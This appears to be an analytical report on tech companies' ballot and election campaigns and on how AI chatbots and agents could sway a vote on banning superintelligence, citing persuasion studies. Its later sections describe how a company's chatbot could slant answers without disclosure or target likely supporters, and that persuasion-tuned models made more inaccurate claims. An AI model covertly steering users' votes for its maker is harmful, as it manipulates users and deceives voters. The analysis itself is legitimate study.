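CalMatters reported that more than 50 Native American tribes and tribal organisations opposed the measure. Certain kinds of gambling had long been legal in California only at casinos on tribal land, and the tribes saw online betting as a serious threat to that business. Victor Rocha of the Indian Gaming Association, which represents tribal casinos, described their aim as "let's stomp this thing into the ground". Unlike the unions in 2020, the tribes could match their opponents' advertising.

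In February 2022, 45% of likely voters leaned towards legalising sports betting and 33% leaned against. By early November, 64% opposed the online measure. In UC Berkeley's polling, people who had seen many ads were more opposed than people who had seen few or none. This shows that support can fall amid heavy advertising when both sides can afford it, but it doesn't prove that the companies' own ads backfired, because many of the ads came from the tribes. The companies' main argument was that the measure would raise money for homelessness, which voters may have found hard to believe of a gambling company.

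Lyft lost a vote on a different measure on the same day. Proposition 30 would have raised income tax on people earning over $2 million a year, mostly to pay for electric cars and charging stations, with the rest going to wildfire prevention. State rules required ride-hailing companies to switch almost entirely to electric vehicles by 2030, so Lyft stood to benefit from the subsidies. It gave over $45 million to the campaign for the measure, most of the campaign's money. Governor Newsom appeared in advertisements that attacked the measure as a scheme to help one company, and about 42% of voters supported it.

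Lyft seems to have relied mostly on conventional advertising for Proposition 30. It had little to threaten riders with in an in-app message, because they could still order a Lyft whichever way the vote went. The measure's defeat is therefore some evidence that customers who like a company's service don't automatically support it on other questions. The evidence is weak because tax increases often fail and nobody knows how Lyft's regular riders voted.

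### Measures that never reached the voters

After Proposition 22, the app companies tried to pass a similar measure in Massachusetts. Lyft alone gave over $14 million to the campaign. In June 2022 the state's highest court kept the measure off the ballot because it combined unrelated subjects, which the state constitution forbids. The measure would have made drivers contractors and also limited the companies' liability when drivers injured people.

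The companies tried again for 2024. This time, on 27 June, the court let them go ahead, but the same day Uber and Lyft settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general and agreed to drop the measure. They promised to pay $175 million and guarantee drivers $32.50 for each hour of engaged time. This was more than twice the state's minimum wage, whereas Proposition 22 had guaranteed 120% of California's plus a payment for mileage. The settlement left drivers as contractors for the time being. In November, Massachusetts voters approved a separate measure that allowed drivers to unionise.

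The difference in pay shows what the unions might have won in California if they could have forced a settlement. But Massachusetts officials had a strong lawsuit close to a verdict. California's attorney general also had a strong case, but once Proposition 22 passed, the state could no longer use it to make the companies treat drivers as employees, and only the claims over earlier years went ahead.

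Uber soon backed another California initiative, which would have limited the fees of lawyers who represent people injured in car accidents, so that victims kept at least 75% of what they won. It would also have limited the medical costs that victims could recover. Its official title began "Limits automobile accident victims' recovery of medical expenses" (California Secretary of State, 2026), which was even less flattering than the title of Proposition 22.

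Trial lawyers responded by qualifying their own initiative, which would have made ride-hailing companies more liable for sexual misconduct against riders and drivers. According to CalMatters, the lawyers had raised about $77 million and Uber had set aside $78 million. In June 2026 the two sides agreed to withdraw both measures in return for a bill in the legislature. Uber's backers withdrew theirs on 25 June.

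Under the deal, Uber received much less than it had asked for. It gave up its proposed limit on lawyers' fees. It got a ban on lawyers recommending medical providers with whom they had direct ties, and a cap on some medical costs, but only for crashes involving ride-hailing vehicles. In return, it accepted stricter checks on its drivers, which it had often resisted elsewhere. It had to check their backgrounds every year and reject those with certain convictions from the previous seven years.

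CalMatters noted that interest groups in California regularly pay for initiatives that they hope to trade for legislation. Uber's campaign was therefore not simply a failure. The app companies had tried to make such a trade in 2019. This time, Uber's opponents could match its spending and had a measure that would hurt the company. OpenAI also proposed a California initiative that never reached the ballot.

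### Billionaires with money but no app

On 3 November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January. A health workers' union sponsored it, and 90% of the money would have gone to health care. As of the 9 November count, 52.9% had voted No, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

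Published figures for the campaign over California's wealth tax seem to contradict each other. Newsweek reported that the main opposing committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, including over $100 million from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, gives a higher total for all the billionaires. But Griffiths (2026), in *California Is Spending More on Ballot Measures Than the Rest of America*, found from Ballotpedia's data that opponents had raised $140.5 million and supporters $33.2 million.

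The likely explanation is that Building a Better California also backed Propositions 41 and 42, two measures meant to cancel the tax. Ballotpedia counted another $172.7 million under Proposition 42. Opponents therefore had about four times as much money as supporters for Proposition 40, and about ten times as much overall.

Nobody seems to have campaigned against the tax through an app. The big donors were individuals, and there is no sign that Google messaged its users about the vote. The tax also would not have taken away a service that voters used. Proposition 40 is therefore a test of what a campaign can do with money alone.

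It's an imperfect test, because the opponents had other advantages. They were defending the status quo, and Newsom was on their side. They could also warn that billionaires would leave, and Brin and Larry Page, Google's other co-founder, had already started moving out before the January cutoff. A UC Berkeley poll in October had 45% in favour, 43% against and 12% undecided, so Yes had 51% of decided voters and finished with about 47%. Late deciders who preferred to leave things alone could have produced that shift without any advertising. But the opponents had been advertising for months before the poll, so it can't measure how popular the tax would have been without their money.

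The two countermeasures had the same main backer but different results. Voters rejected Proposition 41, which would have required a state audit before certain tax measures could go on the ballot, according to KGTV's *California voters reject Proposition 41, AP reports* (2026). Proposition 42, which adds a ban on new taxes on financial assets and other personal property to the state constitution, had 54% in an early count, but its lead shrank. On 13 November the Associated Press said it was set to pass, with a lead of 2.6 points and about 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). These figures were not final as of early December, because the state has until 11 December to post certified results, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results*.

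Proposition 42 is a better comparison with Proposition 22 than the tax is, because its wealthy backers needed people to vote Yes. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) reported in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that billionaires had put $159 million into it. The campaign's mailers and digital ads presented it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts, and firefighters' and police officers' unions promoted it. The app companies had also featured drivers prominently in their 2020 campaign. In both cases, a Yes vote changed the law to block another change that most people had not yet experienced.

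The Yes side for Proposition 42 won narrowly without any in-app messages, which shows that a company could win such a vote without an app. Proposition 22 won by 17 points with similar spending. The apps may have contributed to its larger margin, but the two measures differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to them.

### What separates the wins from the losses

The table compares the campaigns that ended in a decision by voters or politicians. The money column gives amounts in millions of dollars, first for the side of the company or wealthy donors, then for their opponents.

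| Campaign | Money ($ million) | Would a win have kept things as people knew them? | Result for the company or donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, New York, 2015 | About 3; opponents far less | Yes | Won, but the city limited licences in 2018 |
| Airbnb, Proposition F, 2015 | Over 8; under 1 | Yes | Won with about 55% |
| Uber and Lyft, Austin, 2016 | Over 8; far less | Yes | Lost with 44%, but the state overruled the city in 2017 |
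| App companies, Proposition 22, 2020 | 205; 19 | Yes | Won with 58.6% |
| Betting companies, Proposition 27, 2022 | 169; at least as much | No | Lost with about 18% |
| Lyft, Proposition 30, 2022 | Over 45; less | No | Lost with about 42% |
| TikTok, Congress, 2024 | Mostly in-app messages | Yes | Lost, but the president postponed enforcement |
| Billionaires, Proposition 40, 2026 | 333, including 41 and 42; 33 | Yes | Won with about 53% |

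Defending the status quo is the factor that best matches the results. Every winner in the table asked people to keep what they had, and both campaigns for something new lost. This supports DiCamillo's explanation of Proposition 22, that a Yes vote felt like leaving things alone. But the Austin and TikTok campaigns show that defending a familiar service doesn't guarantee a win.

It is hard to separate the effect of having a service people already use from the effect of defending the status quo, but two cases in the table help. Lyft had a popular service when it campaigned for Proposition 30, but it was asking for something new and lost. The billionaires who fought Proposition 40 won by defending the status quo, though they offered voters no service. Both results suggest that having a popular app may matter less than defending the status quo.

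Companies faced organised, well-funded opponents in the worst defeat, on Proposition 27, and when Uber compromised with the trial lawyers. Such opponents seem to make a company's task much harder, but companies also lost in Austin, where their opponents had hardly any money.

Voters' opinion of the sponsor is the hardest condition to judge, because a defeat can make a company seem to have been unpopular all along. Proposition 30 lost after Newsom told voters it was for Lyft's benefit, but Airbnb won in San Francisco even though its posters had annoyed residents. It may matter more whether someone the public trusts speaks for the company's side. Newsom was on the winning side when he opposed Propositions 30 and 40 and when he endorsed 42, though he may have avoided causes he expected to lose.

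These comparisons are suggestive at best. The table has only eight campaigns, five of them in California, and two were not popular votes. They are also famous cases, often because the result was lopsided or the company did something outrageous. Companies presumably avoid many campaigns they expect to lose, so even a complete list would make mobilisation look more effective than it is. The four conditions come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, so they would need to predict some new results before anyone should rely on them.

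If they do hold, AI companies would have a mixed position in a vote on prohibiting superintelligence. They would be defending the status quo, probably with far more money than their opponents unless wealthy donors took the other side. But no one uses superintelligence, so a person who relies on a chatbot would have no more reason to vote with its maker than a Lyft rider had to vote for Proposition 30, unless the company convinced them that the chatbot was also at risk. Superintelligence could also harm the users themselves, so they might see a prohibition as a rule for their own protection, which is how Austin's riders saw fingerprint checks.

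## What AI companies have done in ballot and election politics

No state or country appears to have voted yet on how AI companies may develop their models. OpenAI came closest to such a vote with an initiative on chatbots and children. AI companies, their executives and their investors have also spent tens of millions of dollars on elections to Congress.

### What a vote on superintelligence could decide

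The United States has no national referendum, so a public vote on superintelligence would depend on the states, about half of which let citizens put laws on the ballot. Voters seem to want to keep that power. *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (Sabino, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Missouri and Montana voters added a right to direct democracy to their constitutions, and voters elsewhere rejected proposals to limit initiatives.

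*AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) counts 2,152 initiatives submitted in California since 1911. Only 19% got enough signatures, and voters passed 35% of those that reached the ballot, so about one in fifteen became law.

A California initiative could ban companies from training superintelligent systems in the state. It could probably also ban the sale of such systems to Californians, even if companies trained them elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California enforce an initiative that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise most of those pigs in other states. But California couldn't stop a company from training a system in Texas and using it there, and it has no authority over the federal government or China.

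Congress could override a state ban by passing a law that displaces state rules on AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to start legal challenges to state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. Klaus and colleagues point out that it suggests leaving child safety to the states. It makes no such exception for superintelligence, so a state ban would be an obvious target.

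A vote abroad would have similar limits. Swiss citizens could write a ban into their constitution, but no leading developer is based in Switzerland.

The choice of state would also affect what companies could spend. *Voters Lead a Backlash Against the Oligarchy* (Baratta and Wimbish, 2026) reported that in November 2026 more than 65% of Montana voters approved Initiative 194, which bans corporations from contributing to campaigns. A corporation that breaks the ban loses its right to do business in the state. If the courts uphold the law, an AI company couldn't pay for a campaign in Montana as Uber did in California.

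### OpenAI and the chatbot initiative

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, turned to the ballot after losing in the legislature. It had sponsored AB 1064, which would have required "companion" chatbots to meet safety requirements before companies could offer them to minors. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. According to GovTech, a news site about government technology, Newsom's main concern was that the bill would amount to a ban on minors' use of the chatbots. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign.

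On 22 October the group's chief executive, Jim Steyer, filed an initiative that would have barred minors from using certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and let people claim damages for harm from chatbots or social media.

OpenAI filed a rival initiative on 5 December. It would have required companion chatbots to tell users under 18 that they were talking to an AI. Developers would also have needed a procedure for conversations about suicide and would have had to report on it to the state every year. CalMatters (2026) reported that these requirements mirrored a bill Newsom had already signed. The initiative would therefore have changed little for OpenAI, except that it might have defeated the stricter initiative it was competing with.

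When two California measures conflict, the one with more votes prevails. According to Ballotpedia, both initiatives went further and included a clause meant to void competing AI safety measures entirely. If both had passed and OpenAI's had received more votes, Common Sense Media's rules would have had no effect. Two similar measures might also have confused voters into rejecting both, leaving OpenAI under existing law.

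The legislature could have amended Common Sense Media's initiative by a simple majority, but amending OpenAI's would have required two-thirds. The higher threshold would have made it harder for later legislators to tighten the law, though not nearly as hard as under Proposition 22, which required seven-eighths.

On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text. The measure would require companies to estimate or verify users' ages, offer parental controls and pay for independent safety audits. It would bar them from targeting advertising at children or letting chatbots simulate romantic relationships with children.

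OpenAI accepted more than its own initiative had offered, but Common Sense Media gave up several demands. The joint measure left out the smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also gave enforcement to the attorney general, whereas Common Sense Media's original measure would have let people sue, as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reported. That concession was probably valuable to OpenAI, which already faced lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven four people to suicide.

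Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had led Airbnb's campaign against Proposition F in 2015. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Lehane said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for "the societal license to be able to operate". The Yes campaign for Proposition 22 also sought trusted allies, but it recruited them to support a text the companies had written, whereas OpenAI partnered with an opponent and had to accept some of that opponent's terms.

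The measure would have amended the state constitution, so it needed 874,641 signatures, or 8% of the votes cast for governor instead of the usual 5%. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote an earlier chatbot law, objected that putting the rules in the constitution would make them too hard to update. OpenAI put $10 million into the campaign. Getting on the ballot would have cost about $13 million at the 2024 average cost per signature, so OpenAI had contributed enough for most of that stage, but far less than a campaign like Proposition 22's would cost.

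Steyer had said from the start that a bill would be better because it would save the cost of a campaign. In February the partners shelved the initiative and turned to the legislature. By the end of March, child-safety advocates had objected to the deal in a letter. One of them told LAist, a Los Angeles news site, that the first warning sign was Steyer's decision to negotiate with OpenAI without the groups that had worked together on earlier bills. Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the country's strongest law of its kind, whether voters or legislators passed it.

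Later that month the group endorsed a chatbot bill by Padilla and two assemblymembers, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). Bauer-Kahan had also written AB 1064. On 10 September Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online, which included limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). LAist counted thirteen bills in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026).

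OpenAI also filed a complaint against the author of a different AI initiative. The author later withdrew the initiative, though this doesn't show that the complaint was justified.

OpenAI used an initiative to gain a place in negotiations, as Uber did with its withdrawn 2026 measure, and never had to win a vote. This resembles the app companies' early manoeuvres in 2019 more than their campaign in 2020. The result was also less favourable to OpenAI than Proposition 22 was to the app companies, because California ended up with more rules on chatbots than before.

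OpenAI may have compromised because it expected to lose. Steyer said that Common Sense Media's polling showed overwhelming support in both parties for stronger protections. In polling by Klaus and colleagues, Californians were more evenly divided, with 46% concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43% not concerned. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people can be unworried about their own family and still want rules for children.

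### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their backers spent far more on candidates than on initiatives. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

The AI industry has funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to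 elections.

AI super PACs had raised $107 million by mid-August (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Over the whole campaign, they spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The app companies had spent more than twice as much on Proposition 22 alone, all on the same side. A vote on superintelligence could divide the AI companies, and its opponents might then have a rich ally that the unions lacked in 2020.

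The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

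Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

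Several reports concluded that the money had backfired. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, described a survey of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had taken money from an AI super PAC. The survey's sponsor, Guardrails Action, belongs to an alliance that opposes AI companies' political spending. Respondents also learned about the money from the question itself, whereas many voters would never have heard about it.

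The election results are weak evidence that the spending lost votes for the candidates it supported. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio. Democrats also won control of Congress, so many of the Republicans the super PACs backed would probably have lost anyway.

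High win rates are just as unreliable. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reported that the main cryptocurrency network claimed success in 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

These results are weak evidence of how AI companies would do in a vote on superintelligence. The New York primary is the most relevant case, because Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can persuade people to a similar extent in primaries and ballot measure contests. Neither network got the result it wanted in that primary.

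### What the data centre votes add

The AI industry won only one of November's 41 local votes on data centres, in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B, a news organisation that serves Black communities, reported this in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

In February and March, months before the midterms, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed American adults and found that 49% opposed building new data centres in their area, while about one in five were in favour. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win in November.

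A vote to limit data centres keeps the neighbourhood as it is, so voters' preference for the status quo worked against the companies. In a vote on superintelligence, both sides could claim to defend the status quo. The companies could say that a prohibition would interfere with AI that people already use, and their opponents could say that it would prevent a dangerous new technology. The opponents' argument resembles the one that defeated the data centres, but it would have to persuade voters without a local grievance to support it.

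### What voters say about superintelligence

In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Someone who holds both views could still oppose a prohibition.

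Polls about stopping superintelligence, or about powerful AI more generally, get very different answers depending on the question. Some of the sponsors have an interest in the result. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette produced the survey *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) for the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. The firm released another survey in 2026, which Mousicos (2026) described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI. Quinnipiac University, whose poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has no obvious stake.

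| Poll | Sample | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show that it can be controlled | 82% agreed |
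| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Which of four options US AI companies should choose | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |

The 82% probably overstates support for a ban. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and few would say companies should build something they can't control. The lower Quinnipiac figure is probably closer to firm support for stopping, because respondents could choose slowing development instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

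A ballot measure offers only Yes or No, so the people who want to slow down would decide the result. If everyone in the Quinnipiac poll voted, a prohibition could pass with the 30% who want to stop and a little over two-fifths of those who would rather slow down. That seems achievable, though a permanent ban would be harder to pass than one that ended once developers had shown their systems to be safe. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), from a progressive news site, reports strong support for the bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, but that support could shrink once opponents start advertising.

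Uber and Lyft started from a better position in 2020 than AI companies would. They mostly had to protect a lead in the polls, whereas AI companies would have to overcome opposition to superintelligence. Voters also had a good opinion of the apps, while in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

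If the measure were a prohibition, though, the AI companies would have a large advantage, because they would need only a No vote, which undecided voters usually choose. Online sports betting and the wealth tax in Proposition 40 both lost after leading in earlier polls. A prohibition that started with 58% support could easily fail.

Companies might be able to defeat a prohibition on superintelligence without changing voters' minds about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A company could write an initiative that set fairly mild standards, include a clause like the one in OpenAI's 2025 filing, and urge people who want to slow AI down to vote for it. If both measures passed and the milder one got more votes, the clause could void the prohibition.

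### Whether AI companies have campaigned through their apps

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have used its chatbot to show users a campaign message like Uber's 2020 pop-ups. Reporters would almost certainly have noticed a message shown to millions of people, as they did with Uber and TikTok. They could more easily have missed emails to selected customers or a message shown in only one city.

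AI companies have had few occasions to campaign through their chatbots. OpenAI shelved its initiative long before any vote, and the super PACs are legally separate from the companies whose executives fund them. A message in the chatbot would also carry the company's name, which is a disadvantage when three-quarters of the public distrust the people in charge. An AI company might therefore prefer to let an organisation like Common Sense Media speak for it.

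## What a chatbot could do in a campaign that an app notification could not

In 2020 Uber could show customers a few sentences while they ordered a ride. An AI company's chatbot could discuss a ballot measure with each user, answer their objections and help them decide how to vote. No AI developer appears to have campaigned this way, so the best evidence on how many votes such conversations could win comes from experiments and from surveys of how voters already use chatbots.

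### How the two channels differ

| | Uber's pop-up in 2020 | A chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible audience | Roughly a quarter of registered California voters used Uber and Lyft at least monthly | About half of US adults use chatbots, but several companies share them |
| Who starts | The company | Usually the user |
| Content | One fixed message | A reply to what each user asks |
| Label | "Paid for by Uber" | None |
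| Can opponents see it? | Yes, from any customer's screenshot | Only the answers that users share or testers collect |

The chatbot figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey that McQue (2026) cites in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a report for the US public radio network NPR. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users worldwide by October 2025.

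Uber's pop-up reached people who weren't thinking about the election, while a chatbot's answer reaches only people who bring the subject up. But an AI company could use both pop-ups and answers, because its chatbot is also an app. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that directs people to a nonpartisan guide when they ask its chatbot, Claude, about registering or voting. A company could put a campaign message in a banner like this.

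The lack of a "paid for by" label on a chatbot's answers may matter more than its ability to hold a conversation. Someone who reads "paid for by Uber" knows whose interests the message serves. A chatbot could slant an answer without saying anything false, by giving three good arguments against a measure and one weak argument for it, and the user could not easily notice what was missing. It is also unclear whether such an answer would count as political advertising under California's disclosure rules, which predate chatbots.

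### Voters who ask for advice

Some people now open a chatbot to find out how to vote, whereas people opened the Uber app in 2020 to get a ride. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported in October that voters were asking ChatGPT to research their ballots and even to choose for them.

Polls differ widely on how many Americans use AI for election information. In AP-NORC's October poll, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports a lower figure from a survey of 5,273 adults the same month, who were asked about the 2026 elections. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that two in five Americans told the National Conference on Citizenship they had used AI to look up election information.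 AP-NORC's figure includes people who only planned to use AI, and the two-in-five figure may include people who only wanted to know where to vote. Pew's figure is probably the best estimate of how many people had consulted a chatbot about the elections by mid-October.

Chatbots sometimes recommend candidates. When pushed, four of the five that NPR tested produced lists of people to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's report.

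The same NPR report covered a study of how often chatbots give voters wrong information. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe over 150,000 answers from seven AI services to questions that people commonly type into Google. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers, but the nonprofit told NPR that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*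 (Nix, 2026) reports an earlier study, which found that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

These errors show that an AI company only partly controls what its chatbot tells voters. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for their chatbots to get reliable election data, but Schaul and Duncan, who examined more than 3,000 AI-written voter guides for the Washington Post, often traced mistakes to unreliable websites that the chatbots had cited. The errors are not evidence of political slant.

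An AI company's opponents can use this lack of control. Unions could not put their messages in Uber's app, but anyone can publish web pages and talk to reporters. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the citations that Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner counted, and campaign websites supplied 4.6%. A well-reported local story about the dangers of superintelligence could therefore appear in the answers of a chatbot whose maker opposed the measure.

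### Agents that start the conversation

AI companies have begun to sell personal agents, which can act for a user without waiting for a question. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects. Meta has a rival agent, Muse, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

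An agent could reach people who hadn't asked about the election, as Uber's notifications did, and then discuss the measure with anyone who replied. It might mention the vote in a daily summary, or remind only likely supporters to return their ballots. Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have used its agents in any of these ways.

For now the audience is fairly small. If Muse's users were spread evenly across the two countries, about a million of them would live in California. People who let an agent read their email may be especially annoyed if it campaigns, and they can disconnect it.

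### The experiment on a ballot measure

The most relevant experiment is in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025). One of the paper's four studies was about Question 4, a Massachusetts measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs, which voters rejected in November 2024.

Lin and colleagues explained the measure to 501 people, who rated their position from 0 (strongly No) to 100 (strongly Yes) and wrote down their reasons. Each person then talked with an AI model. Strong opponents (below 20) and strong supporters (above 80) got either an AI that argued against their position or a control conversation. Everyone in between got an AI that argued for one side or the other. Afterwards, participants rated the measure again.

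Strong opponents who talked to the Yes AI were 14.8 points more favourable than those in the control group. The No AI moved strong supporters by 5.6 points. In the middle group, people who talked to the Yes AI were 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to the No AI. If both AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people in that group by about 11 points.

These effects are large, but they are measured in points on a scale of support, and a person who moves from 5 to 20 would still vote No. The groups were also small, with only 99 strong opponents in total, so the true effect on those opponents could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

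In the other three studies, people said how they would vote in a presidential or parliamentary election. In the United States, 2,306 people discussed the 2024 election with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris AI raised the share who would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the Trump AI raised Trump's share by 1.4. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. Canadians and Poles were easier to persuade than Americans, perhaps because Americans had firmer opinions of their candidates.

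A measure on superintelligence might resemble the psychedelics question more than the presidential race, because the ballot would show no party label. But people have years of personal experience with AI, much of which has made them wary, so they may be harder to persuade than Massachusetts voters were on psychedelics.

In the American conversations, Harris supporters who talked to the Harris AI also rated their chance of voting 2.4 points higher than before, and the Trump AI had a similar effect on Trump supporters. A chatbot could therefore help a company by getting its existing supporters to vote, even if it changed nobody's mind.

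### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, explains where this persuasive power comes from. *Science* published it in the same month. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. They had to send only two messages to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

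Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much the conversation itself added by having some participants instead read a persuasive message of about 200 words, written by the same model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the conversation was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the fixed message. With the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. The fixed message still had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. An Uber pop-up is much shorter than 200 words, and nobody paid Uber's customers to read it, so the gap between a pop-up and a conversation could be larger.

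Tailoring the argument to the person, using information such as their age, party and existing views, added only 0.4 points on average. In the Polish study by Lin and colleagues, removing personal information made no clear difference. An AI company knows a great deal about its users from their past conversations, but these results suggest that this knowledge wouldn't help it much in persuading them. It might be more useful for choosing whom to contact.

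Facts, or claims that looked like facts, mattered much more. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions for how to persuade. The best one, to give people a lot of information, was 27% more effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. When Lin and colleagues told their models to avoid facts and evidence, the difference in effect between the two sides' AIs shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

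The persuasive models were also less accurate. In fact-checking, 81% of the models' claims across the whole study were rated accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI set up to be as persuasive as possible would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

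The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade more people. More likely, a model makes false claims when it is pushed to produce dozens of claims and runs out of true ones. A company could therefore check its chatbot's claims and lose little persuasive power, though the chatbot might have to make fewer of them.

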